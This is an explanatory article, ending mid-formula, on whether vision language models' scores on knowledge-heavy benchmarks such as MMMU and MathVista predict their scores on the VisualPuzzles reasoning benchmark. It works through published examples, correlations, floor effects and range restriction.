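# Do strong scores on knowledge-heavy visual benchmarks predict performance on knowledge-light reasoning puzzles?

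## What separates a knowledge-heavy visual test from a knowledge-light one?

A vision language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input, such as a photograph, bar chart or page of sheet music with a question, and answers in text. Many papers call this a "multimodal large language model". Recent versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are vision language models, as are many models that anyone can download.

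Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare these models. The model receives an image and a question and writes a reply, often with several lines of working. A program then extracts the final answer and checks it against the known answer. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model got right.

Questions in a knowledge-heavy visual benchmark usually require prior knowledge of specialist facts or methods. In a knowledge-light one, a solver can work out the answer from the picture, the question and common sense. Rankings of vision language models often rely on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, so it matters whether high scores on them predict success on puzzles that need almost no knowledge. The answer depends heavily on what the tests contain, and at least as much on what "predict" means.

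### Two knowledge-heavy tests

The standard example of a knowledge-heavy visual test is MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning. Yue, Ni and colleagues (*MMMU*, 2023) had about 50 college students gather questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites in their own fields. The team left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects need a picture, and it discarded roughly a tenth of the collected questions as too easy. The test has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, including music, accounting, clinical medicine and mechanical engineering. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest take a short written answer. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, reasonably likens MMMU to a "qualifying exam".

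One of its music questions shows two notes on a staff. The solver must name the interval between them, choosing from a perfect sixth, compound perfect fourth, major sixth or minor sixth. Someone who reads music can see that the notes are G and E flat. Counting letter names from G up to E gives six, so the interval is some kind of sixth. A major sixth spans nine semitones (the smallest steps on a piano keyboard) and a minor sixth spans eight. G to E flat is eight semitones, so the answer is a minor sixth. A person who has never studied music can't work this out by reasoning alone.

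*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) covers only mathematics, but its images vary widely and include geometry diagrams, function plots, tables, scientific figures and ordinary photographs. Its 6,141 questions come from 28 existing datasets and three new ones. About 55% are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a list as the answer. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) still calls it one of the most authoritative tests of visual mathematics.

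A typical geometry item shows a right triangle ABC with the right angle at C, side AC equal to 8 and side AB equal to 10, and asks for the sine of angle B. The solver must know that sine is the opposite side divided by the hypotenuse (the longest side). The side opposite B is AC, so the answer is 8/10, or 4/5. Knowing the definition isn't enough to answer correctly, though. Google's Bard chatbot, one of the models that Lu and colleagues tried in 2023, recalled the definition and wrote down 8/10, but then said that 8/10 equals 3/5.

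### Five kinds of puzzle

Knowledge-light tests come in many forms. The five puzzle types in *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of puzzles with four answer options each, are a convenient way to sort them. The examples below all come from that paper.

Algorithmic puzzles involve following or devising a step-by-step procedure. In an easy one, a large triangle is cut up by seven squares, and the solver must say how many more triangles than squares there are. This mainly requires counting. There are ten triangles, including the outer one, so the answer is three.

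In an analogical puzzle, the solver finds the relationship between one pair of things and applies it to another pair. In one example, the picture shows bread next to a knife, then a log next to a blank. The options are a shed, a cleaver, an axe and some sliced butter. The answer is the axe, because it is the tool for cutting logs, as a knife is for cutting bread. The cleaver is a distractor for solvers who look only for something that cuts.

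Deductive puzzles call for conclusions that follow from given premises. Six teams, A to F, each play every other team once, over five rounds of three simultaneous matches. A diagram shows one televised match per round: A–B, C–D, A–E, E–F and A–C, in that order. In which round does D play F? The solver only has to read five pairs of letters, and the rest is inference:

- Team A meets B, E and C in rounds 1, 3 and 5, so it must meet D and F in rounds 2 and 4.
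- In round 2, D is busy with C. So A plays F in that round, which leaves B to play E.
- Team E has now met B, A and F in rounds 2 to 4, and still has to meet C and D in rounds 1 and 5.
- In round 5, C is busy with A. So E plays D then, and must have played C in round 1.
- Round 1 therefore consists of A–B, C–E and D–F, and the answer is round 1.

In inductive puzzles, the solver instead infers a rule from examples. One puzzle shows a row of hexagons, each containing a line that changes position from one hexagon to the next, and the solver picks the hexagon that continues the series. The line's clockwise movement is fairly easy to see, but the solver also has to work out the angle of each step to find the answer.

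Spatial puzzles require the solver to picture and manipulate shapes, distances or orientations. For example, drawings show a sheet of paper being folded into a paper plane, then a single hole being punched through the finished plane. The solver must work out how many holes the unfolded sheet will have by following each fold and counting the layers under the punch. The punch goes through eight layers, so the sheet has eight holes.

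The types overlap. Song and colleagues told their annotators to choose the category that *best* described each puzzle, and some choices could easily have gone the other way. Counting the left hands in a row of hand symbols was classed as algorithmic reasoning, while counting the children who hold a neighbour's hand with their right hand was classed as spatial reasoning, so a difference in scores between two of these categories deserves some caution.

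### How light is "light"?

Every visual puzzle requires some knowledge, and Song and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. The log puzzle is trivial for anyone who knows what an axe is for, but can't be solved without that knowledge. Nearly all the puzzles assume that the solver can count, tell left from right and read an arrow. Some also rely on the conventions of puzzle-setting. In one analogical item, the solver must choose an option that makes two rows of abstract figures as similar as possible while also showing the "uniqueness" of the second row. People who have sat exams of this sort will know what that means, but a newcomer has to guess.

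A few items come close to school subjects. One deductive puzzle shows a food web of pond animals, and the solver must say what happens to the dragonfly nymphs if all the mayfly nymphs die. Another concerns a rectangle of 2,018 small squares, some black and some white. Each white square contains the number of black squares next to it, and the solver must find the largest possible sum of these numbers. A chessboard colouring gives the largest sum because it makes every shared edge count once. The squares can only form a strip one square wide or a rectangle of 2 by 1,009, and the second has more shared edges, so the answer is 1,009 + 2 × 1,008 = 3,025. This puzzle needs no specialist fact, but a solver with some practice in competition mathematics has a large advantage. Of the 1,168 puzzles, 293 are adapted from MATH-Vision, a mathematics benchmark that Song and colleagues themselves class as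 knowledge-heavy.

Knowledge-heavy tests, in turn, include some questions that require little knowledge. MathVista contains 228 IQ-style puzzles, such as finding the number that follows 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19, 25, 32. The answer is 40, because the steps grow by one each time. MathVista also has an item in which the solver reads two candy prices, 6 cents and 7 cents, off a table and adds them. MMMU is more consistently knowledge-heavy, but the knowledge needed for some of its questions fits in one sentence. In one economics question, the solver must find the equilibrium interest rate on a graph. Anyone who learns that "equilibrium" means the point where the supply and demand curves cross can read off the answer, 8%.

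Questions that test specialist knowledge also require perception and reasoning. Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 wrong answers by GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model. The experts attributed 35% of the errors to misperception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Those shares will have changed with newer models, but the questions still require perception, knowledge and reasoning.

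So the two labels mark different regions of one scale. Song and colleagues count an average of 3.9 separate concepts per MMMU question and 1.1 per puzzle in their own test. Still, the tests share so much that it would be odd if scores on them were unrelated.

### What "predict" can mean

Song and colleagues concluded that strong performance on knowledge-heavy benchmarks does not necessarily "translate to success" on puzzles. That could mean at least three things: that a model scoring 80% on one test scores much lower on the other, that the best model on one test isn't the best on the other, or that the two tests draw on different capacities inside the model. People easily confuse these claims, which need quite different evidence.

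The four models and all the scores in this example table are invented. Every question on the three tests has four options.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy test | Puzzle test | Very hard puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| B | 70% | 45% | 24% |
| C | 60% | 35% | 27% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 25% |

Every model scores far lower on the puzzle test than on the knowledge-heavy test, with model A dropping 30 points. Knowledge-heavy scores therefore don't predict how high a model's puzzle score will be. But the models rank in exactly the same order on both tests, so the model with the highest knowledge-heavy score is also the best puzzle-solver.

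The usual measure of this kind of agreement is correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it, take each score's distance from the average of its column. For the knowledge-heavy test the distances are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and for the puzzle test they are 10, 5, −5 and −10. Multiply them in pairs and add up the products, then divide by a term that removes the effect of how widely each column spreads:

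$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{350}{\sqrt{500 \times 250}} \approx 0.99$$

Subtracting 20 points from every puzzle score would not change this correlation, because each score would stay the same distance from the average. So a general drop in scores, however steep, is no evidence that one test fails to predict how models rank on the other. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is exactly 1 here.

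In the last column, all four models score within two points of 25%, the chance level, which is the average score from guessing randomly among four options. On a test of 1,000 such questions, luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 points in either direction, so the models' order is mostly luck. Scores this close to chance contain almost no information about how the models differ, a problem called a floor effect. The correlation with the knowledge-heavy test is exactly zero, but because of the floor effect, this is not evidence that hard puzzles require a separate ability.

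Chance also distorts comparisons higher up the scale. Suppose that a model solves some share of the puzzles and guesses blindly on the rest. Model A's 50% then means that it solved a third of them, and model D's 30% means that it solved about one in fifteen. The raw scores make A look less than twice as good as D, when by this reckoning it solved five times as many. (Real models can often rule out an option or two, so the correction is rough.)

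The chance level also differs between benchmarks. It is 25% for Song and colleagues' puzzles and 23.9% for the main portion of MMMU, but only 17.9% for MathVista, where random guessing earns nothing on questions without answer options. The same raw score can therefore represent different degrees of success. Human scores are also hard to compare, because the participants and test conditions differed. Yue and colleagues' student experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on MMMU, while Lu and colleagues' participants scored 60.3% on MathVista. The MMMU group were final-year students who answered questions in their own subject with textbooks at hand. The MathVista group were online workers with at least a high-school education, who had 20 minutes for five questions. Score levels depend on how hard the questions are and who takes the test, so a difference in level is the weakest of the three grounds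 for saying that one test fails to predict another.

Shared ability is the hardest of the three to establish, and even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't prove it. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. In the same way, larger models with more and better training may improve at medicine and at paper-folding for separate reasons. Psychologists call this an issue of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Better evidence would come from training a model on only one kind of task and checking whether its score on the other kind changes.

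## What did the VisualPuzzles study do, and what did it find?

Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released VisualPuzzles in April 2025 to test visual reasoning with as little specialist knowledge as possible. A model that does well on MMMU because it knows a lot about finance and medicine should lose that advantage on puzzles that need neither. The team tested 33 vision language models, all from early 2025 or before, the newest of which were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Models released since then score a good deal higher. The study appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the same conclusions as the 2025 version.

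### How the team built the test

The 1,168 puzzles come from five sources.

| Source | Puzzles | What the team took from it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision, a test of mathematics problems with images | 293 | Questions, adapted |
| SMART-101, a set of children's puzzles | 247 | Images, with new questions |
| China's civil service exam | 224 | Logic questions, translated by hand |
| Textbooks and online resources | 210 | Questions, reworked |
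| VASR, a set of analogies between photographs | 194 | Questions |

From these, the team selected only items it considered knowledge-light. The answer options are pictures in 57% of the puzzles and text in the rest.

The VASR items probably make up most of the 211 analogical puzzles. In one, the first photograph shows a dog sniffing in the grass, and its partner shows a small rodent among plants. The next photograph shows a dog eating from a bowl, and the solver has to choose its partner. The answer is the photograph of a mouse eating, because the animal changes while the activity stays the same.

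MATH-Vision, a knowledge-heavy mathematics test, supplied a quarter of the puzzles. Such a test can include questions that need only counting or careful looking, but whether these puzzles are knowledge-light depends entirely on how strictly the team selected them. About 63% of all the puzzles use material from three existing research datasets, so some of the images may have been in models' training data.

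Annotators timed themselves solving each puzzle to label its difficulty. A puzzle was easy if it took less than a minute, medium if it took one to three minutes, and hard if it took more than five minutes or the annotator gave up. The guidelines have no label for puzzles that take between three and five minutes. By these labels, 46% of the puzzles are easy, 39% are medium and 15% are hard.

The hard puzzles are spread very unevenly across categories, though. Of the 178 in the test, 127 are inductive. Nearly all the inductive puzzles also have pictures as answer options. The inductive category in VisualPuzzles therefore consists largely of hard puzzles with picture options, while almost two thirds of the spatial puzzles took annotators less than a minute. These differences in difficulty and answer format affect nearly every comparison between categories.

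### Measuring how much knowledge the puzzles need

The figures of 3.9 concepts per MMMU question and 1.1 per puzzle come from what Song and colleagues call knowledge concept checklists. They picked 50 questions at random from each test and drew up a checklist for every one:

1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, received the question, its image and the correct solution. It listed each piece of knowledge that a solver needs to reach that solution.
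2. GPT-4o then turned each piece into a short open question with an answer key, leaving out the details of the original problem.
3. Two human annotators corrected the list. They deleted questions that were unnecessary, repetitive or about a skill rather than a fact, looked for missing concepts and fixed wrong answers. The annotators agreed with each other 87.8% of the time.
4. The number of questions on the list served as the measure of how much knowledge the original problem needs.

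One question on an MMMU checklist is about arbitrage pricing theory, which estimates an asset's expected return from its sensitivity to several economic factors, while one on a puzzle's checklist is about what "distance" means in geometry. Each counts as one question, so the averages probably understate the difference in how much knowledge the tests require. The third step biases the comparison in the other direction, because annotators were told to delete questions about skills. Much of what people learn by practising for puzzle exams is skill, such as knowing which features of a figure tend to matter.

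The team also asked the models the checklist questions and called the share of correct answers "knowledge accuracy". Many models scored above 90% on the checklist questions for VisualPuzzles, but most scored below 60% on the checklist questions for MMMU. Smaller models often fell below 50% on the MMMU set, and only the largest came close to 80%.

This is the most convincing part of the study. If a model can define every concept on a puzzle's checklist but still gets the puzzle wrong, the error isn't due to a lack of those facts. The model may have misread the picture, reasoned badly, or been unable to apply a definition it knows, so more textbook knowledge of the same sort is unlikely to help much.

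The evidence that the puzzles need more *complex* reasoning is weaker. The team prompted GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to solve 200 questions from each test in explicit steps, using first-order logic, a formal language for exact statements, and without skipping anything. People checked that the solutions were complete, and a language model then classified each step as logical reasoning or not. The share of logical steps averaged 71.5% on MMMU and 82.1% on the puzzles (75.1% and 87.0% for GPT-4o, 67.9% and 77.3% for Gemini).

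So a larger share of the puzzle solutions is reasoning, which fits the checklist result, but that doesn't mean the reasoning is harder. A solution of just two logical steps would score 100% on this measure, while a long physics derivation that also recalls a few formulas would score lower.

### How people did

Seventy volunteers provided the human baseline. The median volunteer solved 75.0% of the puzzles. The 95th-percentile score was 89.3%, and the 5th-percentile score was 57.5%. Song and colleagues emphasize the 5th-percentile score because no model reached it. But only three or four of the 70 volunteers scored below it, so it could easily have been a few points higher or lower with different volunteers.

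The figures for single categories are even rougher. On inductive puzzles, the fifth-percentile score was 0%. Someone guessing at random on 20 four-option questions has less than a 1% chance of getting them all wrong, so each volunteer probably answered only a few inductive puzzles.

### How the models did

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people and some of the models solved. The models were told to think step by step. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.5-13B are open models, which anyone can download.

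| | Overall | Deductive | Algorithmic | Analogical | Spatial | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human median | 75.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| Human 5th percentile | 57.5 | 37.0 | 68.1 | 25.0 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 57.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 33.0 |
| o3 | 54.0 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| o1 | 51.8 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 68.3 | 34.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
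| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.3 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 48.3 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42.3 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 46.9 | 29.5 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The best model, o4-mini, scored half a point below the human fifth percentile overall, a gap of about six puzzles. But it scored far above the fifth percentile in the analogical, deductive and inductive categories, and on analogies it did slightly better than the median person.

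On the analogy puzzles, o4-mini, o3, o1 and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above the human median. This doesn't fit Song and colleagues' statement that models fall short of people especially on analogical and inductive reasoning, at least for analogies. The widest gap between people and models is in the spatial category, where the median volunteer solved 90% of the puzzles, o4-mini solved half as many, and GPT-4o did about as well as random guessing. Most of these puzzles took people less than a minute, so difficulty for humans can't explain the gap.

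Every model scored fairly close to chance on the inductive puzzles, between 20.6% and 33.0%. Guessing on 209 four-option questions would average 25%, but luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 3 points, and the luckiest of 33 guessers would usually reach about 31%. Only o4-mini did better than that, by about 2 points. People also found these puzzles hard, with a median score of 50%, so the scores don't show whether models are bad at induction itself or the inductive puzzles in this test are simply harder than the others.

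The same imbalance makes some of the finer comparisons unreliable. The team reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.2-90B, a large open model from Meta, falls to 10% on hard analogies, but the test has only ten of these, so the model got one right. The team also found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 58% of the hard puzzles with text options and 20% of those with picture options, and took this as a sign that models struggle to compare several pictures. The gap may instead reflect difficulty with induction, because 127 of the 145 hard puzzles with picture options are inductive and none of the 33 with text options are.

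Models released since have closed much of the overall gap with humans. Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, list OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57.3%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 61.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.5%, just below the human median. It is therefore no longer true that no model reaches the human fifth percentile. The pattern across categories has changed less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, solved 83.5% of the deductive puzzles but only 47.6% of the spatial and 38.8% of the inductive ones.

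### Does more knowledge or a bigger model help?

Song and colleagues compared each open model's knowledge accuracy with its overall score on the same benchmark. The correlation was 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. They conclude that filling gaps in knowledge is central to success on MMMU but matters less on VisualPuzzles. However, many models score close to full marks for knowledge on VisualPuzzles, so a strong correlation would be hard to get there.

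VisualPuzzles also reports no clear relationship between a model's size and its puzzle score. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The open models ranged from half a billion to 90 billion parameters. The claim is fair when comparing models from different developers. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, with 72 billion parameters, scored 30.8%, slightly less than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 3 billion.

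Within a family of models from the same developer, however, the larger model nearly always did better. Qwen2.5-VL went from 31.2% at 3 billion parameters to 32.1% at 7 billion and 42.3% at 72 billion. Llama-3.2 rose from 29.4% to 34.1%, and Qwen2-VL from 26.0% to 34.9%. The team tested seven open families in more than one size, and in six of them the score rose at every step. Some of the steps are too small to mean anything, and the exception, Cambrian, fell by only 2.4 points. Still, the results show a fairly ordinary benefit from size, and comparing models within a family removes many of the differences in training data and design that complicate comparisons across developers.

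### Does thinking for longer help?

The team tested many of the models on each puzzle with two prompts, one telling them to think step by step and the other telling them to reply directly with the letter of an option. Thinking step by step (chain of thought) helped the stronger models. GPT-4o's score rose from 34.0% to 41.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 38.6% to 42.3%. Several small models did worse with it, including Qwen2-VL-2B, which dropped from 31.3% to 26.0%, about the score expected from guessing.

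A thinking mode goes further. The developer trains the model to produce a long chain of thought, often with false starts and corrections, before it answers. In early 2025 this had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, so Song and colleagues compared three reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts:

- OpenAI's o1 scored 51.8%, against 41.3% for GPT-4o.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.2% with thinking and 48.3% without.
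- Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 42.2% with thinking and 45.0% without.

The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with thinking switched on or off. Thinking raised its MMMU score from 71.8% to 75.0%. In the Gemini pair, the thinking version scored 11 points higher on analogies but 6 to 9 points lower in each of the algorithmic, deductive and spatial categories.

To find out why the extra text didn't help Claude, the team looked in its chains of thought for branching, where the model tries an alternative line of reasoning, and re-validation, where it checks an earlier step. On MMMU, both were associated with higher accuracy. Claude did both more often on the puzzles, but there they had no significant link to whether it answered correctly. In one puzzle about the arrangement of chairs, it considered all four options, decided that any of them could be correct, and picked the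 one with the "cleanest profile view". The text of Claude's responses was also very similar with and without thinking, averaging 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Song and colleagues suggest that going back over its reasoning helps a model on MMMU because it gives the model another chance to recall a relevant fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. If the model has misread the picture, reasoning again from the same misreading will not correct it.

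The study's conclusion that thinking modes show no consistent benefit holds for these three pairs, but training for reasoning may still help on puzzles. The four best models in the study (o4-mini, o3, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are all reasoning models, and a later pair shows a small gain. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the non-thinking models on answers in the standard format and the thinking models on long chains of thought. Jin and colleagues list the largest Qwen3-VL at 54.7% on VisualPuzzles in its non-thinking version and 57.2% in its thinking version.

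### How Claude answered, and where it went wrong

The team also recorded whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, worked out an answer before considering the options or started from the options and eliminated the unlikely ones.

| Questions | Answer first | Options first |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| VisualPuzzles with picture options | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| VisualPuzzles with text options | 98.3% | 1.7% |

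Song and colleagues take this large difference as a sign that models approach the two tests differently, though the figures describe only one model. On MMMU the model can often recognise an implausible option without solving the problem. The wording of the questions could also account for part of the difference, because "which of these statements is correct?" can't be answered without reading the options, while "how many triangles are there?" can.

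The team analyzed 100 wrong answers by the same model. They attributed 56% to faulty reasoning, 21% to misperception, 17% to mistakes about space or orientation, and 4% to misunderstanding the text or image. In the other 2%, the model declined to answer. From this they conclude that reasoning is the greatest challenge for models on the test.

The boundary between the first two kinds of error is unclear, as the puzzle with seven squares and ten triangles shows. Claude counted 11 triangles (four small ones along the bottom edge, three on the left, three on the right and the large outer one), so it answered four instead of three. The team classed this as a reasoning error because the model had counted a triangle twice. But the arithmetic and logic were correct, so the mistake could equally be called a misreading of the picture. In the puzzle about the row of hands, Claude found eight left hands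 where there are four. The team attributed this to orientation, but it is also a failure to see what is in the image.

Reclassifying a few such cases would change the ranking of causes. When Jin and colleagues sorted the errors of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same benchmark, perception errors were the largest group, at 54.8%. Both breakdowns can be accurate, since Jin and colleagues studied a different model and defined their categories differently. But the 56% is not a firm basis for saying that puzzles mainly expose weak reasoning.

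### Are the five categories separate abilities?

If the five kinds of puzzle draw on different abilities, a model that scores well in one category won't necessarily score well in another. Song and colleagues found that correlations between models' scores in different categories ranged from 0.11 to 0.94, with the highest between algorithmic and deductive puzzles. They argue that because people use distinct mental processes for different kinds of reasoning, the high correlations may mean that models are relying on shortcuts that happen to work in several categories.

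The deductive scores give some support to this. When the 22 open models answered without any working, all of them scored above 25% on deductive puzzles. The smallest, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, scored 37.5%, although it was within a percentage point of chance in each of the other four categories. A model that weak is unlikely to be deducing much. More probably, some of the puzzles can be answered without deduction, perhaps because the wording of the options makes the answer easier to guess or because some answer letters are correct more often than others.

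The high correlations could also arise without shortcuts, because better models may be better at several things at once. People who score well on one reasoning test likewise tend to score well on others. The floor effect makes low correlations likely wherever inductive scores are involved.

### What the authors concluded

Song and colleagues argue that more parameters and knowledge may not be enough for robust visual reasoning, and that progress on their puzzles has to come from better reasoning. They recommend methods that encourage structured reasoning, such as thinking modes, which they say can substantially improve results, especially on hard questions. That fits poorly with their own comparison, in which two of the three thinking models did no better than their ordinary counterparts.

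The team acknowledges two limits besides the everyday knowledge that the puzzles still require. The puzzles may not represent the visual problems that people want models to solve. Because every question is multiple choice, the test also can't measure how well a model constructs its own answer, such as a drawing or a written explanation.

Developers now use the benchmark alongside the tests the team wanted to distinguish it from. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the Chinese company Baidu, groups VisualPuzzles with MMMU and MathVista under the heading "STEM and Reasoning".

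The study's main claim is that success on knowledge-heavy tests doesn't necessarily carry over to knowledge-light puzzles. The evidence for this is a list of 27 models' scores on MMMU and VisualPuzzles. All 27 scored lower on VisualPuzzles. People did too, with listed scores of 88.6% on MMMU and 80.1% on the puzzles. The listed puzzle score is somewhat higher than the volunteers' median of 75.0%.

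## Do that study's own scores show a failure of prediction?

In a plain-language summary for ICML in 2026, Song and colleagues again warned that success on knowledge-heavy tests may not carry over to their puzzles. The 27 models they list do score much lower on the puzzles, averaging 34.8% compared with 55.4% on MMMU. That drop doesn't show whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other. Song and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two tests, but it is high when calculated from their list.

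### The order of the models mostly carries over

Across the 27 models, MMMU and VisualPuzzles scores have a correlation of 0.89. The rank correlation is 0.95.

The 27 models form 351 pairs. In 321 of them, the model with the higher MMMU score also has the higher puzzle score. The order flips in 26 pairs, and the other four are ties. Half of the flips involve Gemini 1.5 Pro or the small Qwen2-VL-2B, both of which do better on the puzzles than expected from their MMMU scores.

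A high correlation between two AI benchmarks is not very surprising. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which compares academic benchmarks with tests of economically useful work, reports an average rank correlation of 0.79, with every pair of benchmarks positively correlated. Still, if puzzles were an exception to this pattern, we would expect a correlation lower than 0.95.

Song and colleagues also point out that models ranking highly on MMMU often drop substantially on the puzzles. These drops are mostly arithmetic. The 12 models with at least 60% on MMMU score 27 points lower on the puzzles on average, and the other 15 score 16 points lower. The weaker models have less room to drop because random guessing already gets 25% on the puzzles.

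MathVista predicts the puzzle scores less well than MMMU does. Across the 23 listed models that have MathVista scores, the correlation with the puzzle scores is 0.71 for MathVista and 0.86 for MMMU. This would be surprising if specialist knowledge stopped a test from predicting puzzle scores, because MMMU is more consistently knowledge-heavy than MathVista.

On MathVista, OpenAI's o1 scored 73.9%, far above the human figure of 60.3%, but on the puzzles it scored 51.8%, far below the listed human figure of 80.1%. Eleven other models beat the human figure on MathVista, and one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, solved only 31.2% of the puzzles. So beating the human figure on MathVista doesn't show that a model will match people on the puzzles.

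Among those 12 models, the correlation between MathVista and the puzzles is just 0.40. Much of the trouble comes from a difference between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's services, and open ones:

| Models above the human figure on MathVista | MathVista | MMMU | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models, average | 67.3 | 69.5 | 45.2 |
| Eight open models, average | 68.6 | 60.9 | 34.2 |

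The two groups are level on MathVista, but the closed models are 11 points ahead on the puzzles. They are also about 9 points ahead on MMMU, so MMMU reflects the puzzle gap better than MathVista does. This may be because most of MathVista's questions come from existing datasets, which makes it easy for developers to train on similar questions, but that is a guess that nothing in the list could confirm.

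### How well can MMMU predict one model's puzzle score?

A correlation describes a whole group. To predict the score of a single model, the standard method is to fit the straight line that makes the squared errors as small as possible. For these 27 models it is

$$\text{puzzle score} \approx 8.0 + 0.484 \times \text{MMMU score}$$

A model that scores 70% on MMMU should therefore score about 42% on the puzzles, and each extra 10 points on MMMU goes with about 5 extra points on the puzzles. The line's predictions are typically off by 3.7 points. Guessing the average puzzle score for every model would typically be off by 7.8 points, so knowing the MMMU score roughly halves the error.

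That is useful but not precise. For a new model of the same sort, the 95% prediction interval extends about 8 points above and below the predicted score. This total width of about 16 points is more than half the span of the listed puzzle scores, which run from 25.3% to 51.8%.

The table gives the line's predictions for the 12 models with at least 60% on MMMU.

| Model | MMMU | Predicted puzzle score | Actual puzzle score | Difference |
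|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.2 | 45.9 | 51.8 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 75.0 | 44.3 | 48.3 | +4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.8 | 42.8 | 48.3 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.7 | 42.7 | 45.0 | +2.3 |
| QvQ-72B | 70.3 | 42.0 | 37.9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.2 | 42.0 | 42.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 41.5 | 41.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 41.1 | 42.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 64.5 | 39.2 | 34.9 | −4.3 |
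| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 39.2 | 32.1 | −7.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2 | 38.1 | 45.4 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 60.3 | 37.2 | 34.3 | −2.9 |

The errors are systematic. Six of the seven closed models did better on the puzzles than the line predicts, and four of the five open ones did worse. Puzzle scores therefore also depend on something that MMMU doesn't measure and that differs between the two groups, perhaps the amount or kind of training.

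People fit the line far worse than any model, so whatever relationship holds among models doesn't extend to them. The human MMMU score of 88.6% would predict a puzzle score of 51%, but the listed human score is 80.1%. Different people took the two tests, which makes the comparison rough but is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

The largest reversal in the table is between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B. Gemini trails by 2.3 points on MMMU but leads by 13.3 points on the puzzles. Chance typically shifts the gap between two puzzle scores by about 2 points, so it can't explain a lead that large.

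The reversal may instead come from combining scores from two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores in the list, 62.2% on MMMU and 63.9% on MathVista, match those on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models* page for the May 2024 version. In September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced a newer version with particular gains in mathematics and vision. That version scores 67.7% on MMMU, above Qwen2-VL-72B. Song and colleagues don't name the version they ran on the puzzles. If it was the newer one, the reversal disappears and the line's error for Gemini shrinks from 7.3 points to less than 5.

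The other model in the pair, Qwen2-VL-72B, also has doubtful scores. It is listed twice, with and without the label "Instruct" (which marks a version trained to follow instructions), and both rows have identical MMMU and MathVista scores. Song and colleagues probably used one set of published figures for both. Leaving out the row without the label raises the correlation across the list from 0.89 to 0.90. A pair of models that rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test is the best-known kind of evidence against prediction, but this pair comes from two of the least reliable rows in the list.

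### What happens when all the models are strong?

People usually need benchmarks to choose between models that are all fairly good, rather than to compare o1 with a model that has half a billion parameters. The correlation is lower among fairly good models, at 0.75 for the 12 in the table above.

Some drop is unavoidable, even if the line and the typical error around it are the same everywhere. When models have very different MMMU scores, the differences that the line predicts are much larger than the errors. When their MMMU scores are similar, the predicted differences are small but the errors are as large as before, so the errors change more of the ranking. This effect is called range restriction. Height likewise predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

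A textbook formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

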